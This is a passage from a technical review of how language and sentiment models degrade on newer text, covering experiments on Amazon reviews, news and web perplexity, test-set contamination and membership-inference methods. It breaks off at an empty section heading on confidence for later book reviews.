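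They had more success with self-labelling, in which a model trained on old reviews predicts the labels of newer ones and a new model then trains on both sets. This raised BERT's score by 1.6 points and RoBERTa's by 1.4, more than half of what RoBERTa gained from real labels. The old model's predictions contain no information about how customers now rate products, so the gain must have come from the newer text or from having more text. This suggests that part of the loss on Amazon was also due to unfamiliar wording. Retailers have little need for the method, because new reviews come with star ratings.

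Developers can also make a model less dependent on the period of its training data. Huang and Paul (2018) gave each word one general weight and a separate weight for each period. They trained on all but the last period, then tested on the last one using only the general weights. Compared with ordinary training, this raised F1 from 83.1 to 87.9 for restaurant reviews, from 89.5 to 92.4 for music and from 88.6 to 89.2 for hotels. The ordinary classifiers had evidently learned some associations that were useful only for their own period.

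### Amazon reviews up to 2023

The newest large experiment on reviews is Holzinger and Colletti's *Drift Happens*, from July 2026. They divided 300,000 reviews from 2014 to 2023 into 20 half-year periods, kept back 30% of each period for testing, and retrained every model after each period on the reviews accumulated so far. They weighted the squared errors equally across the five ratings, so one-star reviews as a group counted as much as the far more common five-star ones.

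They compared two groups of models. Twelve were small networks that learned to predict ratings from RoBERTa's representations of the words. Holzinger and Colletti list these as trained from scratch, but that is true only of the small networks, since RoBERTa was pretrained and stayed fixed. The other seven were pretrained models, frozen except for a final layer of 769 parameters trained on the reviews. None of the 19 models was fully fine-tuned, unlike BERT in the experiments by Koh and colleagues.

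The table shows selected results. The first column of figures gives a model's average error on held-out reviews from the last period it trained on, and the second gives its average error on reviews from all later periods.

| Model | Error in own period | Error on later reviews | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small Transformer | 0.686 | 0.776 | 0.090 |
| Small recurrent network | 0.680 | 0.797 | 0.116 |
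| Medium recurrent network | 0.696 | 0.824 | 0.128 |
| Medium word-averaging network | 0.757 | 0.834 | 0.077 |
| Frozen DeBERTa-v3 | 0.806 | 0.849 | 0.043 |
| Frozen RoBERTa | 0.856 | 0.944 | 0.088 |
| Frozen ModernBERT | 1.022 | 1.086 | 0.064 |

Recurrent networks process a review one word at a time, Transformers relate all the words to one another at once, and word-averaging networks ignore word order. Taking the square root of each error expresses it in stars. The typical error of the medium recurrent network, which had the largest rise of the 19 models, grew from about 0.83 to 0.91 stars. For DeBERTa-v3, which had the smallest rise, it grew from 0.90 to 0.92.

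Newer pretraining data did not reliably make a model more accurate or more stable. ModernBERT dates from 2024, after the last reviews, yet it had the highest error of any model on later reviews. Its error also rose more than that of DeBERTa-v3, which is three years older. Because the pretrained part of each model was fixed, a model's error probably depends a lot on how easily a single layer can extract a rating from its internal representation.

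Holzinger and Colletti conclude that the models that fit their training period most closely lose the most accuracy afterwards, because they rely on wording specific to that period. They advise developers to consider both a model's initial accuracy and how long it will be used before retraining. But on average, all six recurrent and Transformer networks still had lower errors on later reviews than any word-averaging network or frozen model. The recurrent networks fell behind the word-averaging ones only when training ended in the first half of 2014, with errors of 1.07–1.13 against 0.97–1.02, and even then a Transformer had the lowest error. A retailer choosing among these models should usually prefer the one with the lowest error on later reviews, even if its error has risen more.

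The rise was largest for the earliest models. For the recurrent networks, it averaged 0.242 when training ended in early 2014, 0.134 in early 2017, 0.094 in early 2020 and 0.059 in early 2023. The early models were tested on more years of later reviews, but they also had far less training data. The first models trained on only about 10,000 reviews, based on an average of 15,000 per half-year.

The archive ends in September 2023, so the models trained up to that year were tested on only about three months of later reviews. The recurrent networks' error still rose by 0.059, over half the rise for those trained up to early 2020, which were tested on more than three years of later reviews. The word-averaging networks' error rose by 0.056 with the 2023 cut-off and by 0.073 with the 2020 one. The 2023 rises are surprisingly large, because customers' language is unlikely to have changed that much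 in one summer.

One possible reason is that the last few months of reviews were harder to rate, and the rise is not adjusted for that. Another is that the held-out reviews from a model's own period were too easy, because they shared products, reviewers or even text with its training data.

A result in Huang and Paul's 2018 study fits the second explanation. They grouped Amazon music reviews from 1997–2014 by quarter, so that January–March reviews from every year formed one set. Classifiers scored between 94.5 and 95.2 on held-out reviews from the quarter they had trained on, and between 90.9 and 91.8 on the other quarters. The mix of topics hardly varied with the season, and there is no obvious reason for music reviews from March and April to differ by more than three points. Reviews from the same quarter are more likely than reviews from different quarters to come from the same burst of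 activity, such as several reviews by one customer in a week or a wave of reviews of a new album.

If this kind of overlap explains the seasonal gap, the loss of up to 1.1 points that Koh and colleagues measured on Amazon may also be partly due to the newer model having trained on reviews that shared reviewers and products with the test set. Such overlap is less likely to affect Agarwal and Nenkova's comparison, because their newer model trained on data from the three years before the test period.

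### Reports of larger losses

Chawla, Singh and Drori (2021) report considerably larger losses in *Quantifying and Alleviating Distribution Shifts in Foundation Models on Review Classification*. The accuracy of BERT, Google's T5 and AI21 Labs' Jurassic-1 fell by up to 10% when the time period or the mix of sentiment changed, and by 20–40% when the industry or product sector changed.

They agree with Koh and colleagues that a change of product matters more than a change of date, but the sizes of the effects are hard to compare. "Up to 10%" is the worst result in a range of experiments and may come from an unusually difficult pair of periods. If it is the difference between a model's scores on earlier and later reviews, it also includes any change in how difficult the reviews are. And moving from one industry to another may be a bigger change than moving from electronics to clothing within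 Amazon.

The amount of training data could also explain part of the difference. Chawla and colleagues compare their remedy with fine-tuning on 10,000 reviews from the new population, a hundredth of the number Koh and colleagues used to train BERT. If Chawla and colleagues also trained their original models on a few thousand reviews, those models probably relied on fewer words, which is the weakness Lukes and Søgaard identified.

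Chawla and colleagues halved the fall in accuracy by retraining only the old model's final layer on 100–300 new reviews. That is too few reviews to teach a model much new vocabulary, but enough to correct how often it predicts each rating. A change in the mix of ratings may therefore have caused much of the fall.

### Small models with labelled data

Most of the models in these experiments have fewer than 200 million parameters, far fewer than current chat models. Agarwal and Nenkova found that larger versions of BERT and RoBERTa gained less from retraining on newer reviews, but the versions they compared on Amazon reviews had only 65 to 125 million parameters. That range is too narrow to predict how a model thousands of times larger would behave.

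The models in these experiments also differ from zero-shot chat models in that they were all trained on labelled reviews. Much of the measured loss reflects the age of those labels, which a zero-shot chat model doesn't use. Thomas and colleagues tested current models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6, on text from different years, but none of their 12 datasets consists of reviews.

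## Measurements on later text other than reviews

Researchers have tested larger and newer models on other dated text, such as news, scientific papers, web pages and tweets. Language models consistently get worse at predicting later text. Whether they also get worse at a particular task depends largely on how much it relies on new names and facts. Judging sentiment seems to rely on these less than many other tasks do.

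### Predicting the words of later articles

Lazaridou, Kuncoro and colleagues (*Mind the Gap*, 2021) trained a language model with 287 million parameters on text up to September 2017, then measured its perplexity on articles from 2018 and 2019. They compared it with a model of the same design trained on the same amount of text, some of it from 2018 and 2019.

| Text | Older model's perplexity | Newer model's perplexity | Gap | Share of newer model's training text from 2018–19 |
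|---|---|---|---|---|
| News, smaller collection | 22.45 | 21.11 | 6.3% | 6.3% |
| Scientific abstracts | 23.07 | 21.38 | 7.9% | 14.5% |
| News, larger collection | 21.33 | 18.38 | 16.0% | 34.8% |

The gap was widest where the newer model's training data had the largest share of recent text, so 16% is not a general rate of ageing. The gap also grew over the two test years in all three collections.

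In the smaller news collection, the older model fell behind fastest on names and numbers. It did poorly on politicians whose roles had changed, such as Bolsonaro and Pompeo. It fell behind more slowly on common nouns, but these are so frequent that they drove the overall trend. Its predictions worsened faster on articles about politics and sport than on lifestyle articles, which are probably closer to product reviews.

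Lazaridou and colleagues also identified 287 words that were new or had become at least five times as common, such as "Novichok". The older model's perplexity was 110 on these words, compared with 22 on all words. It was 695 on a word's first appearance in an article, but 76 on the second if the first was still in the model's context, because the model could copy the word. Reviews are short, so a product name in the title or first sentence stays in the model's context.

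### Web text year by year

Thomas and colleagues measured the effect of each year's distance separately. For every year in each of their three web collections, they pretrained a new model with 411 million parameters on about 8.2 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). They scored the models by loss, which is the natural logarithm of perplexity. If L(s, t) is the loss on text from year t of a model trained on text from year s, the excess loss is:

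ΔL(s, t) = L(s, t) − L(t, t)

The second term is the same-period baseline, so the excess loss leaves out any difference in difficulty between years. An excess loss of 0.05 means perplexity is about 5% higher, since e^0.05 ≈ 1.05. The largest gap Lazaridou and colleagues found is 0.15 on this scale.

In all three collections, excess loss rose smoothly with the gap between training and test years. It was also higher when a model was trained on an earlier year and tested on a later one than the reverse. One likely reason is that later web pages still mention earlier events, while no page from 2015 mentions COVID-19. Each year's data also includes many older pages, so the measured effect of age is probably smaller than it would be for reviews, which carry the date they were written.

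Models also do worse on text older than their training data. Ngo, Araújo and colleagues (2021), in *No News is Good News*, trained models on web text from 2013, 2016 and 2020 and tested them on news sentences from 2011. The models trained on later text had higher perplexity. A current model may therefore do slightly worse on ten-year-old reviews. If so, researchers who compared new reviews only with those old ones would underestimate any loss on the new ones.

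Language models go out of date much faster on some kinds of text than on others. In *TiC-LM*, Li, Armandpour and colleagues (2025) started with a model trained on web pages from May 2013 and updated it with each of the next 113 monthly collections, up to July 2024. They tested successive versions on text from different periods. The table gives the results for a 3-billion-parameter model trained only on new text in each update. Losses are relative to those of a model trained on all the months together, and the last column is the second minus the first.

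| Text | Loss on text from the same period | Loss on later text | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| PyTorch documentation | −0.002 | 0.175 | 0.177 |
| All web pages | −0.011 | 0.145 | 0.156 |
| News pages | −0.001 | 0.099 | 0.100 |
| Stack Overflow answers | 0.045 | 0.142 | 0.097 |
| Wikipedia pages | 0.015 | 0.059 | 0.044 |
| NumPy documentation | 0.070 | 0.065 | −0.005 |
| Mathematics answers | 0.030 | 0.013 | −0.017 |

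PyTorch and NumPy are both software libraries, but PyTorch is much newer and its documentation changed far more. A difference of 0.177 means about 19% higher perplexity. Li and colleagues found that web collections from before February 2016 were the most useful for the mathematics questions, so the model gradually forgot some of what it needed. The negative figure for mathematics therefore does not mean that later mathematics is easier. None of the seven rows is a good stand-in for product reviews, which combine stable everyday language with a steady supply of new product names.

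### Larger models

Lazaridou and colleagues repeated their test with a model 60% larger. Its perplexity was 5.5% lower, but it fell behind at about the same rate. By the end of 2019, the smaller model with recent training text did better than the larger one without it.

Li and colleagues' results support this. In their shorter training runs, the difference between later and same-period web text was 0.128 for a model with 1 billion parameters and 0.134 for one with 3 billion. Agarwal and Nenkova also report similar trends over time across model sizes, although larger models scored better throughout. They therefore recommend smaller models to researchers who lack the resources to test large ones.

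Fabre, Pilchen and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Data Temporality Impact on Large Language Models Pre-training*, tested open models with up to 14 billion parameters on facts that change from year to year, such as who coaches a basketball team. Within a model family, larger models scored higher, but all the models did worse on more recent years. The decline began before their training cut-offs, and their scores for 2024 were often close to guessing. People keep writing about an event online for years, so a collection of web pages contains far more about events from five years ago than about events from last month.

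The order of the training text also matters. Fabre and colleagues trained two 6-billion-parameter models, one on shuffled web text and the other on web text in date order. The date-ordered model knew recent facts better, though part of this advantage may come from its training text, which ran to 2025, a year later than the other model's. The two models did equally well on general tests of language understanding, so models can differ in what they know about the past year without differing much in how well they understand ordinary English.

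### Why sentiment can survive a rise in perplexity

Perplexity counts every word, while a sentiment classifier needs only enough evidence to choose a label. Suppose a 20-word review contains a new product name that an older model considers 100 times less likely than a newer model does. If the two models give every other word the same probability, the older model's perplexity is higher by a factor of:

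100^(1/20) ≈ 1.26

This 26% gap is wider than any that Lazaridou and colleagues found. But a classifier never has to predict the name, which is part of its input. If the customer writes in the rest of the review that the product stopped charging after a week and nobody answered their emails, both models have enough information to label the review negative.

Lazaridou and colleagues ran two question-answering tests, one that required models to recall facts and one that let them read the facts in a supplied text. In the first, models had to name government officials in 2019 from memory, and accuracy fell substantially as the end date of their pretraining text moved earlier. In the second, models answered 10,000 questions about news articles from 2009 with the article in front of them. A model trained on text up to the end of 2008 and one trained up to the end of 2009 both had an F1 score of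 0.47. Classifying a review is more like the second test, though a one-year gap is too short to rule out a loss over a longer one.

Tweets provide more direct evidence. *A Systematic Analysis on the Temporal Generalization of Language Models* (Ushio and Camacho-Collados, 2024) compared ten models fine-tuned on older tweets with the same models fine-tuned on an equal number of tweets, some of them from the test period. The last column below is calculated from the sizes of the paper's datasets.

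| Task | Average loss with older labels (points) | Share of the newer training tweets from the test period |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting hate speech | 4.5 | 32% |
| Finding and classifying names | 2.4 | 31% |
| Deciding what a name refers to | 1.7 | 46% |
| Identifying topics | 0.8 | 22% |
| Classifying sentiment | −0.1 | 17% |

Ushio and Camacho-Collados attribute the pattern to how much each task depends on names and events. Hate speech detection is among the tasks that depend on them, because the researchers who collected its tweets searched for particular events. Sentiment analysis depends on them less, because the surrounding words in most tweets are enough to show the sentiment.

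The explanation is plausible, but the experiment was less able to detect a loss in sentiment classification than in the other four tasks. Only about a sixth of the newer training tweets for sentiment came from the test period, the smallest share for any task. All ten models had been pretrained on text from that period, so the result concerns only the age of the labels. With 1,344 test tweets, a loss of one point could easily go unnoticed.

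Some opinion words do change over time. Lazaridou and colleagues' older news model had trouble with terms such as "MeToo", where public attitudes had shifted, and Lukes and Søgaard found words in product reviews that had changed polarity. The loss on sentiment should therefore be small but not zero, which fits the loss of about one point on Amazon reviews.

### Larger losses on headlines and paper titles

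*Wild-Time* (Yao, Choi and colleagues, 2022) reports that scores fell by an average of 20% when models were tested on data from later years than those they were trained on. This is weak evidence about reviews, because Yao and colleagues deliberately chose datasets on which scores fell substantially, and four of their six tasks use photographs, satellite images or hospital records. The scores in their main comparison also give a smaller average fall of 11.5 points, or about 15%.

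The two text tasks used DistilBERT, a small version of BERT. Its accuracy at sorting HuffPost headlines by news category fell from 79.4% for the training years to 70.4% for later years. Its accuracy at assigning scientific papers to one of 172 subjects by their titles fell from 53.8% to 45.9%. These figures are not adjusted for difficulty, but Yao and colleagues also trained models on both periods and concluded that harder test items did not cause the falls.

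In the scientific papers, the correct category for similar titles had changed. Yao and colleagues give the example of "neural network attack", a phrase that once suggested a paper on computer security and later more often one on machine learning. This kind of change, called concept drift, is much less likely to affect the category of a review that reports a broken zip.

### Current models on older and newer text

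Thomas and colleagues tested two versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6, released in July 2026, on questions about text from different years. The models had no web access, and the researchers turned off their step-by-step reasoning. On SCIDOCA, the models matched citations in scientific papers from 2012 to 2025 to the cited papers, and scores fell as the citing papers became more recent. On StreamingQA, a set of questions about news from 2007 to 2020, scores rose as the news became more recent.

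Neither trend measures what happens after a training cut-off. The StreamingQA articles end in 2020, years before GPT-5.6 was released. The web may contain more about the later events, or the later questions may be easier. In SCIDOCA, the possible answers are the other papers that the same article cites, so the task would become harder if later articles cited more papers. Only a same-period baseline could separate these explanations.

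Scores can change a great deal for reasons other than a training cut-off. Thomas and colleagues asked two of Google's Gemma 3 models to judge from a picture and a title whether Reddit posts from 2012–2019 were true or fake. Accuracy rose substantially with the year of the post, although all the posts predate the models' August 2024 cut-off and every year had the same number of true and fake posts.

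### What newer data recovers

As with reviews, the kind of newer data that restores a score helps to identify why it fell. Lazaridou and colleagues kept training their older model on articles as they appeared. This closed about a fifth of the gap with the newer model in both news collections. For scientific abstracts, it reduced perplexity from 23.07 to 20.98, below the newer model's 21.38. Perplexity fell most on new words, from 110 to 66. Much of the difficulty, then, was unfamiliar vocabulary that a model can learn from unlabelled text. The updated model also became worse at predicting older articles.

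Mixing old text into each update limits this forgetting. Li and colleagues used half new and half old text, with a learning rate that fell over time. Their updated model nearly matched models retrained from scratch every two years, while using 2.6 times less computing power. Old text improved performance on mathematics and NumPy but hurt it on Stack Overflow and PyTorch, where much of the old text was out of date.

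Newer background knowledge can help even with events that no training text covers. *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs* (2026) reports tests of six open models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, on questions drawn from web pages published after all of their training text. Updating the models on dated text raised macro F1 for five of them, and the average gain was 2.8 points on a 100-point scale. Llama 3.1 8B lost 0.7 points.

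Results conflict on whether newer pretraining text also helps a model that is then fine-tuned on old labels. Ushio and Camacho-Collados found no consistent benefit on tweets. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023) covers 28 models with 1.5 billion parameters, pretrained on different selections of text. A mismatch in date between the pretraining text and the test lowered scores, and fine-tuning did not make up for it. The paper also repeats the fine-tuning experiments by Luu and colleagues, with similar results, so the ages of the pretraining text and of the labels both seem to matter. Ushio and Camacho-Collados used models with at most 354 million parameters and tested only on tweets, and either difference might explain the disagreement.

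Newer labels help more reliably. Thomas and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to classify software vulnerabilities by root cause, using examples either from all previous years or from the most recent year alone. With the same number of examples, training on the most recent year gave higher average accuracy on the following year's vulnerabilities in all 20 comparisons, by 2.63 points on average. The set from all previous years included some recent examples, so training only on older ones would probably have given lower accuracy still. The gain could reflect a change in wording or in the mix of root causes.

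For pretraining text, the benefit of using only recent years depended on the subject. Thomas and colleagues found that models trained on only the last five years of web pages usually predicted the next year's web pages and medical abstracts better than models trained on all earlier years. For scientific preprints, neither choice was clearly better.

A developer might hope to prepare a model for future text without waiting for any, by continuing the changes that recent training has made. Madaan, Chopra and Cho (2025), in *Temporal Generalization*, tested this idea on news, scientific papers and images. If θ stands for all of a model's internal numbers, the simplest version is:

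θ(future) = θ(now) + α × [θ(now) − θ(previous)]

Setting α = 1, which changes the model again by as much as it changed in the last period, did worse than using the latest model. Even when the researchers used future data to choose α, the best value was often below 1 and sometimes negative, which means moving the model back towards its earlier state. Averaging past models did not reliably help either. Scaling down all the latest model's parameters slightly lowered perplexity on news but worsened results on the *Wild-Time* tasks.

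Madaan and colleagues conclude that no method can work for every kind of future change without assumptions about how the data will change. For example, "Novichok" was among the words that Lazaridou and colleagues found hardest for models to predict, and a model could not have learned from 2017 text that the word would appear often in the news a year later.

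## Whether older tests are inflated by text the model has already seen

A model may score lower on new reviews because language has changed, or because its training data contained the older reviews and inflated its score on them. Newer training text would help only if language has changed. If the older score was inflated, the lower score is the accurate one.

### How reviews and their stars reach the training data

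*An Open Source Data Contamination Report for Large Language Models* (2023) distinguishes input contamination, where only the text of a test appears in the training data, from input-and-label contamination, where the correct answers appear too. Both can happen with reviews. A web crawl can collect a customer's text from a product page but miss the star rating if the page displays it as an image. Public review datasets store the text and rating together, and other websites host copies. Developers can also include whole datasets in instruction tuning, which is further training on tasks with worked answers.

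Recalling the stars raises a score only on reviews that the model would otherwise get wrong. Suppose a model is right on a share a of unseen reviews and recalls the stars of a share r of the older test reviews. If those reviews are no harder than the rest, its score on the older test is:

a + r × (1 − a)

A model that predicts 75% of star ratings correctly would score 78% if it recalled the ratings for 12% of the reviews. On an easier positive-or-negative task, where the model is already right 95% of the time, the same recall would add only 0.6 percentage points.

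A review's text without its star rating gives the model no answer to recall, so having seen it should help less than having seen both. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Investigating Data Contamination for Pre-training Language Models* by pretraining small GPT-2 models with and without sentences from SST-2, a set of film-review sentences labelled positive or negative. Accuracy was 48.3% without the sentences, 54.9% with their text, and 51.0% with the text, prompt and label. But always answering "positive" would have given 55.8%, so none of the models had really learned the task. The differences are therefore weak evidence about more capable models.

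Magar and Schwartz (2022), in *Data Contamination*, mixed labelled film-review sentences into BERT's pretraining text and then fine-tuned the model to predict the labels. They compared its accuracy on test sentences included in the pretraining text with its accuracy on unseen sentences drawn at random from the same dataset. With 200 copies of each sentence among 60 million tokens of Wikipedia, accuracy was almost 40 points higher on the seen sentences. With 100 copies among 600 million tokens, the advantage was less than one point, although the pretrained model could still recall some of the labels.

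Current models train on far more text than this, so any single dataset makes up a smaller share of it. But they are also far larger, and in the same experiments a larger BERT memorised more and gained 2–4 points when its pretraining text was more extensive. The smaller BERT's small advantage may therefore not carry over to a chat model.

A model may not recall a review and its star rating even after being trained directly on them. The BERT model that Koh and colleagues trained on Amazon reviews predicted the ratings of those reviews no better than it predicted the ratings of later ones.

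Instruction tuning can also raise scores by giving a model practice at the task. In *Task Contamination*, Li and Flanigan (2023) found eight SST-2 examples in the instruction data for Alpaca, a fine-tuned version of Meta's LLaMA. Alpaca scored 14.6% higher than LLaMA on SST-2, but it also gained 24.2% on a task with no examples in that data, so the eight examples may not be the reason. Practice at classifying reviews should help with new reviews as well as old ones, so it would not create a large gap between them unless the model also remembered particular old reviews or learned associations that had since gone out of date.

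### Tests from before and after the cut-off

Li and Flanigan compared 12 models, including several versions of GPT-3, on 16 classification datasets. In 136 of the 192 model-dataset pairs, the dataset came out before the model's training cut-off, and in the other 56 it came out afterwards. Models were significantly more likely to beat a baseline that always gives the most common answer when the dataset came out before the cut-off. The researchers also asked models to produce examples of each task, and treated success as a sign that the model had trained on it. In 51 of the 56 later pairs, they obtained no examples, and only one of those 51 scores was significantly better than the baseline.

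The same pattern could have appeared if newer datasets were harder, so Li and Flanigan checked how well fine-tuned models did on each dataset. Those scores had no relation to the year of release (R² = 0.001). They also found that one update to GPT-3 raised scores on datasets from before 2021 but lowered them on later ones. A general improvement in following instructions would not explain that difference.

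SST-2 is the only dataset of reviews among the 16, and it dates from 2013, before any of the models. The study therefore doesn't compare old reviews with new ones. It compares different tasks, and a model's training may simply not have covered the newer ones.

Roberts, Thakur and colleagues (2023), in *Data Contamination Through the Lens of Time*, tested GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 on one type of task, programming problems that the website Codeforces released between 2010 and 2023. Of these, 6,738 came from before the models' September 2021 cut-off and 1,378 from after it. They also counted how often each problem's name or number appeared on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. If the models were recalling solutions, they should do better on problems that appeared more often on GitHub, but only among those from before the cut-off.

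GPT-4's results fit this prediction. After adjusting for difficulty, each one-unit rise in the logarithm of a problem's GitHub count raised GPT-4's odds of passing a test case by 4.5% before the cut-off and by 0.0% after it. The 95% confidence interval after the cut-off ran from −1.4% to +1.4%, so a lack of data does not explain the change. The evidence for GPT-3.5 is weaker because its odds rose by 2.5% before the cut-off and 1.4% after it, and the confidence intervals overlap.

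The effect was much larger on Project Euler, a collection of mathematical puzzles for which the researchers asked for only the final answer, usually a single number. For puzzles published before the cut-off, the same rise in the GitHub count raised GPT-4's odds of a correct answer by 47.8%. Neither model solved any of the roughly 70 later puzzles. Memory should matter much less for sentiment, because a model can usually infer it from the review, whereas a puzzle's answer is hard to work out but easy to reproduce from memory.

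Nobody appears to have adapted this design to reviews, but researchers could do so by checking whether a model does better on reviews from widely copied datasets than on similar, rarely copied reviews from the same months.

### Newer models and reworded questions

Zhang, Dev and colleagues (2025) found in *Test of Time* that a drop in accuracy at the cut-off can depend on how researchers write the questions. They had a language model create 1,643 questions from mathematics and physics papers posted between May 2023 and June 2025, then tested eight models with cut-offs within that period. On average, accuracy was 2.2 points higher on questions from papers posted after the cut-off, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.6 to 3.8.

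Scores did fall after the cut-off when models had to fill in words missing from the papers' summaries. In one set of papers, the drop was 3.8 points for GPT-4o-mini, 5.3 for Llama 3.1 405B and 3.5 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In another, three newer models lost between 0.7 and 2.3 points. Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference between the two kinds of test to memory, because a model may recognise a passage it has trained on but not a new question about the same paper.

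They checked this explanation with OLMo 2, a model whose training data are public. For each of 40 papers in those data, they estimated which of 10,000 training documents had most influenced the model's answer. The original paper ranked first for 77.5% of the fill-in questions but only 17.5% of the newly written ones.

Memorisation may not explain the whole drop on the fill-in questions. Lazaridou and colleagues found that language models get worse at predicting words in later scientific abstracts, partly because the vocabulary changes. A model could therefore score lower on later summaries even if it had memorised none of the earlier ones.

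Rewording questions also doesn't remove a drop in accuracy caused by missing knowledge, because the model still has no information about events after its training ended. On questions about dated news events from Wikipedia, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell by 7.6 points after its cut-off with the original wording and by 5.0 points with new wording. GPT-4's accuracy fell by 1.0 point with the original wording and rose by 2.8 points with new wording.

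Zhang and colleagues suggest that a growing number of simple papers may have made the later questions easier, though they did not test this. They also warn that a model can have trained on a test's source material and still show no drop in performance at the cut-off.

### Looking for memorised reviews

If developers publish a model's training data, researchers can search it for test reviews. One common method flags a test item if it shares 13 consecutive words with the training text. This method cannot find reviews shorter than 13 words, and it can wrongly flag a new review that quotes the same product description as a review in the training data.

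For closed models, researchers have to use indirect tests. In *Time Travel in LLMs*, Golchin and Surdeanu (2023) gave GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 the first part of a review, named the dataset it came from and asked for the rest. They tried ten reviews from each of the training and test portions of the IMDB film-review and Yelp datasets. GPT-4 reproduced at least one IMDB training review exactly. They found no sign that either model had memorised the IMDB test reviews or any of the Yelp reviews.

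In a follow-up study, *Data Contamination Quiz* (2023), Golchin and Surdeanu further trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 on 1,000 items from each of two recent datasets. They then tested 100 of these items with the completion method, which identified at most one as text the model had seen.

Their new method was a multiple-choice quiz. The model is shown the original review and three versions with some words replaced by synonyms, and has to pick the original. Models tend to favour certain answer positions, so the researchers put the original in a position the model rarely chose. In the same controlled tests, the quiz identified 70–88% of the items the models had trained on. It wrongly flagged 2–5% of items when a model had trained on none of them, but when a model had trained on half of the items, it wrongly flagged 10–26% of the other half. The table shows the share of 100 test reviews that each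 model recognised. The lower figure in each range adjusts for guessing.

| Model | IMDB | Yelp |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 82% | 80% |
| GPT-3.5 | 46–55% | 12–13% |
| Llama 2 70B | 4–14% | 15–16% |

Correcting GPT-3.5's 13% on Yelp for the quiz's errors gives about 12% with the lower false-alarm rates. The higher rates give 4% or less, so GPT-3.5 may have recognised almost none of these reviews. GPT-4's figures are harder to correct because the researchers did not run the controlled tests on it. GPT-4 also wrote the altered versions, so it might have been able to tell its own wording from a customer's without remembering the review.

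Every option in a quiz question had the same label, so a model could pick the original review by recognising its text alone. Even if GPT-4 had seen four-fifths of the Yelp test reviews, this would not show that it knew their star ratings. The quiz is therefore evidence of input contamination, which should raise sentiment scores less than contamination that includes the labels.

### Tests that mistake age for memory

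Membership tests use a model's word probabilities to estimate whether a text was in its training data. Their accuracy is usually measured by AUC, the probability that a test ranks a randomly chosen training text above a randomly chosen new one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance. For *Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models* (2023), researchers added 200 IMDB reviews to a small training collection, trained a LLaMA model on it and tried to tell these reviews from 200 others. Their test looks for very improbable words, which should be rarer in texts the model has seen. Its AUC was 0.98, but fell to 0.76 when each training step changed the model by a tenth as much.

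These conditions favoured detection because the reviews and other test items stood out from the rest of the training text. *Probing Language Models for Pre-training Data Detection* (2024) reports AUCs of only 0.475 and 0.496 for the same method on two question-answering datasets that had appeared once or twice in a model's pretraining data. Shorter texts are also harder to detect, a particular problem with reviews.

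Many membership tests looked more accurate than they were because researchers evaluated them on old texts the model had seen and new texts it had not. One widely used collection, WikiMIA, has Wikipedia pages about events from before 2017 and after 2022. Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, trained a simple classifier to separate the two groups by their words, without using a language model. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, it identified 94.7% of the older texts, while the best published membership test identified 43.2%. Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024), in *SoK*, found similar differences between the seen and unseen texts in all six collections they examined.

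The same problem would affect a membership test that compared Amazon reviews from 2018 with reviews from 2026. The model might assign lower probability to the newer reviews because they mention new products, and this would look like evidence that it had been trained on the older ones. To avoid this, the test has to compare seen and unseen reviews from the same period.

Reinforcement learning, which developers use to train models to reason step by step, may make detection harder still. In *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025), researchers deliberately trained models on science and mathematics tests. After 156 further steps of reinforcement learning, three detection methods had average AUCs between 0.47 and 0.55. A method that uses a second model for comparison still had an AUC of 0.88 after 64 steps, but outside researchers may not have a suitable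 one that has never seen the test.

### Separating memory from temporal shift

If a model remembers particular reviews, its scores should drop abruptly at its training cut-off, because memory can help only with reviews written before it. Changes in language should usually lower scores gradually, as new products and phrases accumulate. A drop caused by memory should also occur at different dates for models with different cut-offs. But if reviews became harder in March 2025, for example, all models should do worse from that month.

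Pęzik and colleagues tested models on questions about news events, not reviews, and found step changes at different dates for different models. Nobody appears to have published a chat model's month-by-month accuracy on product reviews from before and after its cut-off.

Even a month-by-month test could be hard to interpret. Older reviews have had more time to spread across the web, so a model may have memorized them better than reviews from just before its cut-off. Memorization would then produce a slope too. A sudden event such as the pandemic could produce a step even if the model had memorized no reviews, although that step would come at the same date for every model.

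Another approach is to reword both old and new reviews while keeping their meaning. Let O and N be a model's accuracy on the original old and new reviews, and O′ and N′ its accuracy on the reworded versions. An estimate of the part of the old score due to memory is:

(O − O′) − (N − N′)

Suppose accuracy falls from 84% to 80% when old reviews are reworded, and from 80% to 78% when new ones are. The old reviews lose 2 points more than the new ones, so memory is estimated to account for 2 points, half of the original gap between old and new reviews. The new reviews are needed because rewording can itself lower accuracy, as it did in Madine's experiment. If a language model does the rewording, it may also replace dated phrases with current ones, which would remove some of the difference in language between old and new reviews as well as the effect of memory. Zhang and colleagues applied rewording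 to programming problems and news questions, but no published test appears to have used it to compare old and new product reviews.

The clearest test would use old reviews the model had never seen, such as feedback a retailer collected in 2018 but never published. If the model did as well on these as on public reviews from 2018, memory probably wouldn't explain its high score on the public ones. The two groups would need similar products and customers, though people may still write differently when they know their comments won't be published.

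A developer could avoid that problem by leaving a random set of old reviews out of the training data. *Benchmark Leakage Trap*, a 2026 study of product and film recommendations, comes close to this design. The researchers trained a model on some of the test records, which show what users liked. On a set of film ratings, its AUC rose by 29.3% for the records it had seen and by 2.6% for the others. The pattern was similar for records of Amazon book purchases and ratings, though the task did not involve judging the text of reviews.

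Developers could also use the planted items to correct an inflated score. *Correcting test set contamination by spiking the training data* (2026) describes simulations of this method. On one language-understanding test, the best corrections reduced the error in the estimated score by about two-thirds when the contaminated questions were random. The error fell by less than half when contamination was concentrated among hard questions, and the corrections made the estimate worse when it was concentrated among easy ones.

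Having seen older test reviews in training cannot explain every drop in performance on later ones. Koh and colleagues compared two BERT models, neither of which had been trained on the Amazon test reviews, and the older model still did slightly worse.

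## What scores and confidence say about future reliability

A business can measure a model's accuracy on later reviews by comparing its answers with customers' star ratings. But this works only after the reviews arrive, and it doesn't work for text without ratings, such as emails to customer support. Researchers have therefore asked whether a model's confidence or past scores can be used to predict drops in accuracy.

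### Confidence on later book reviews

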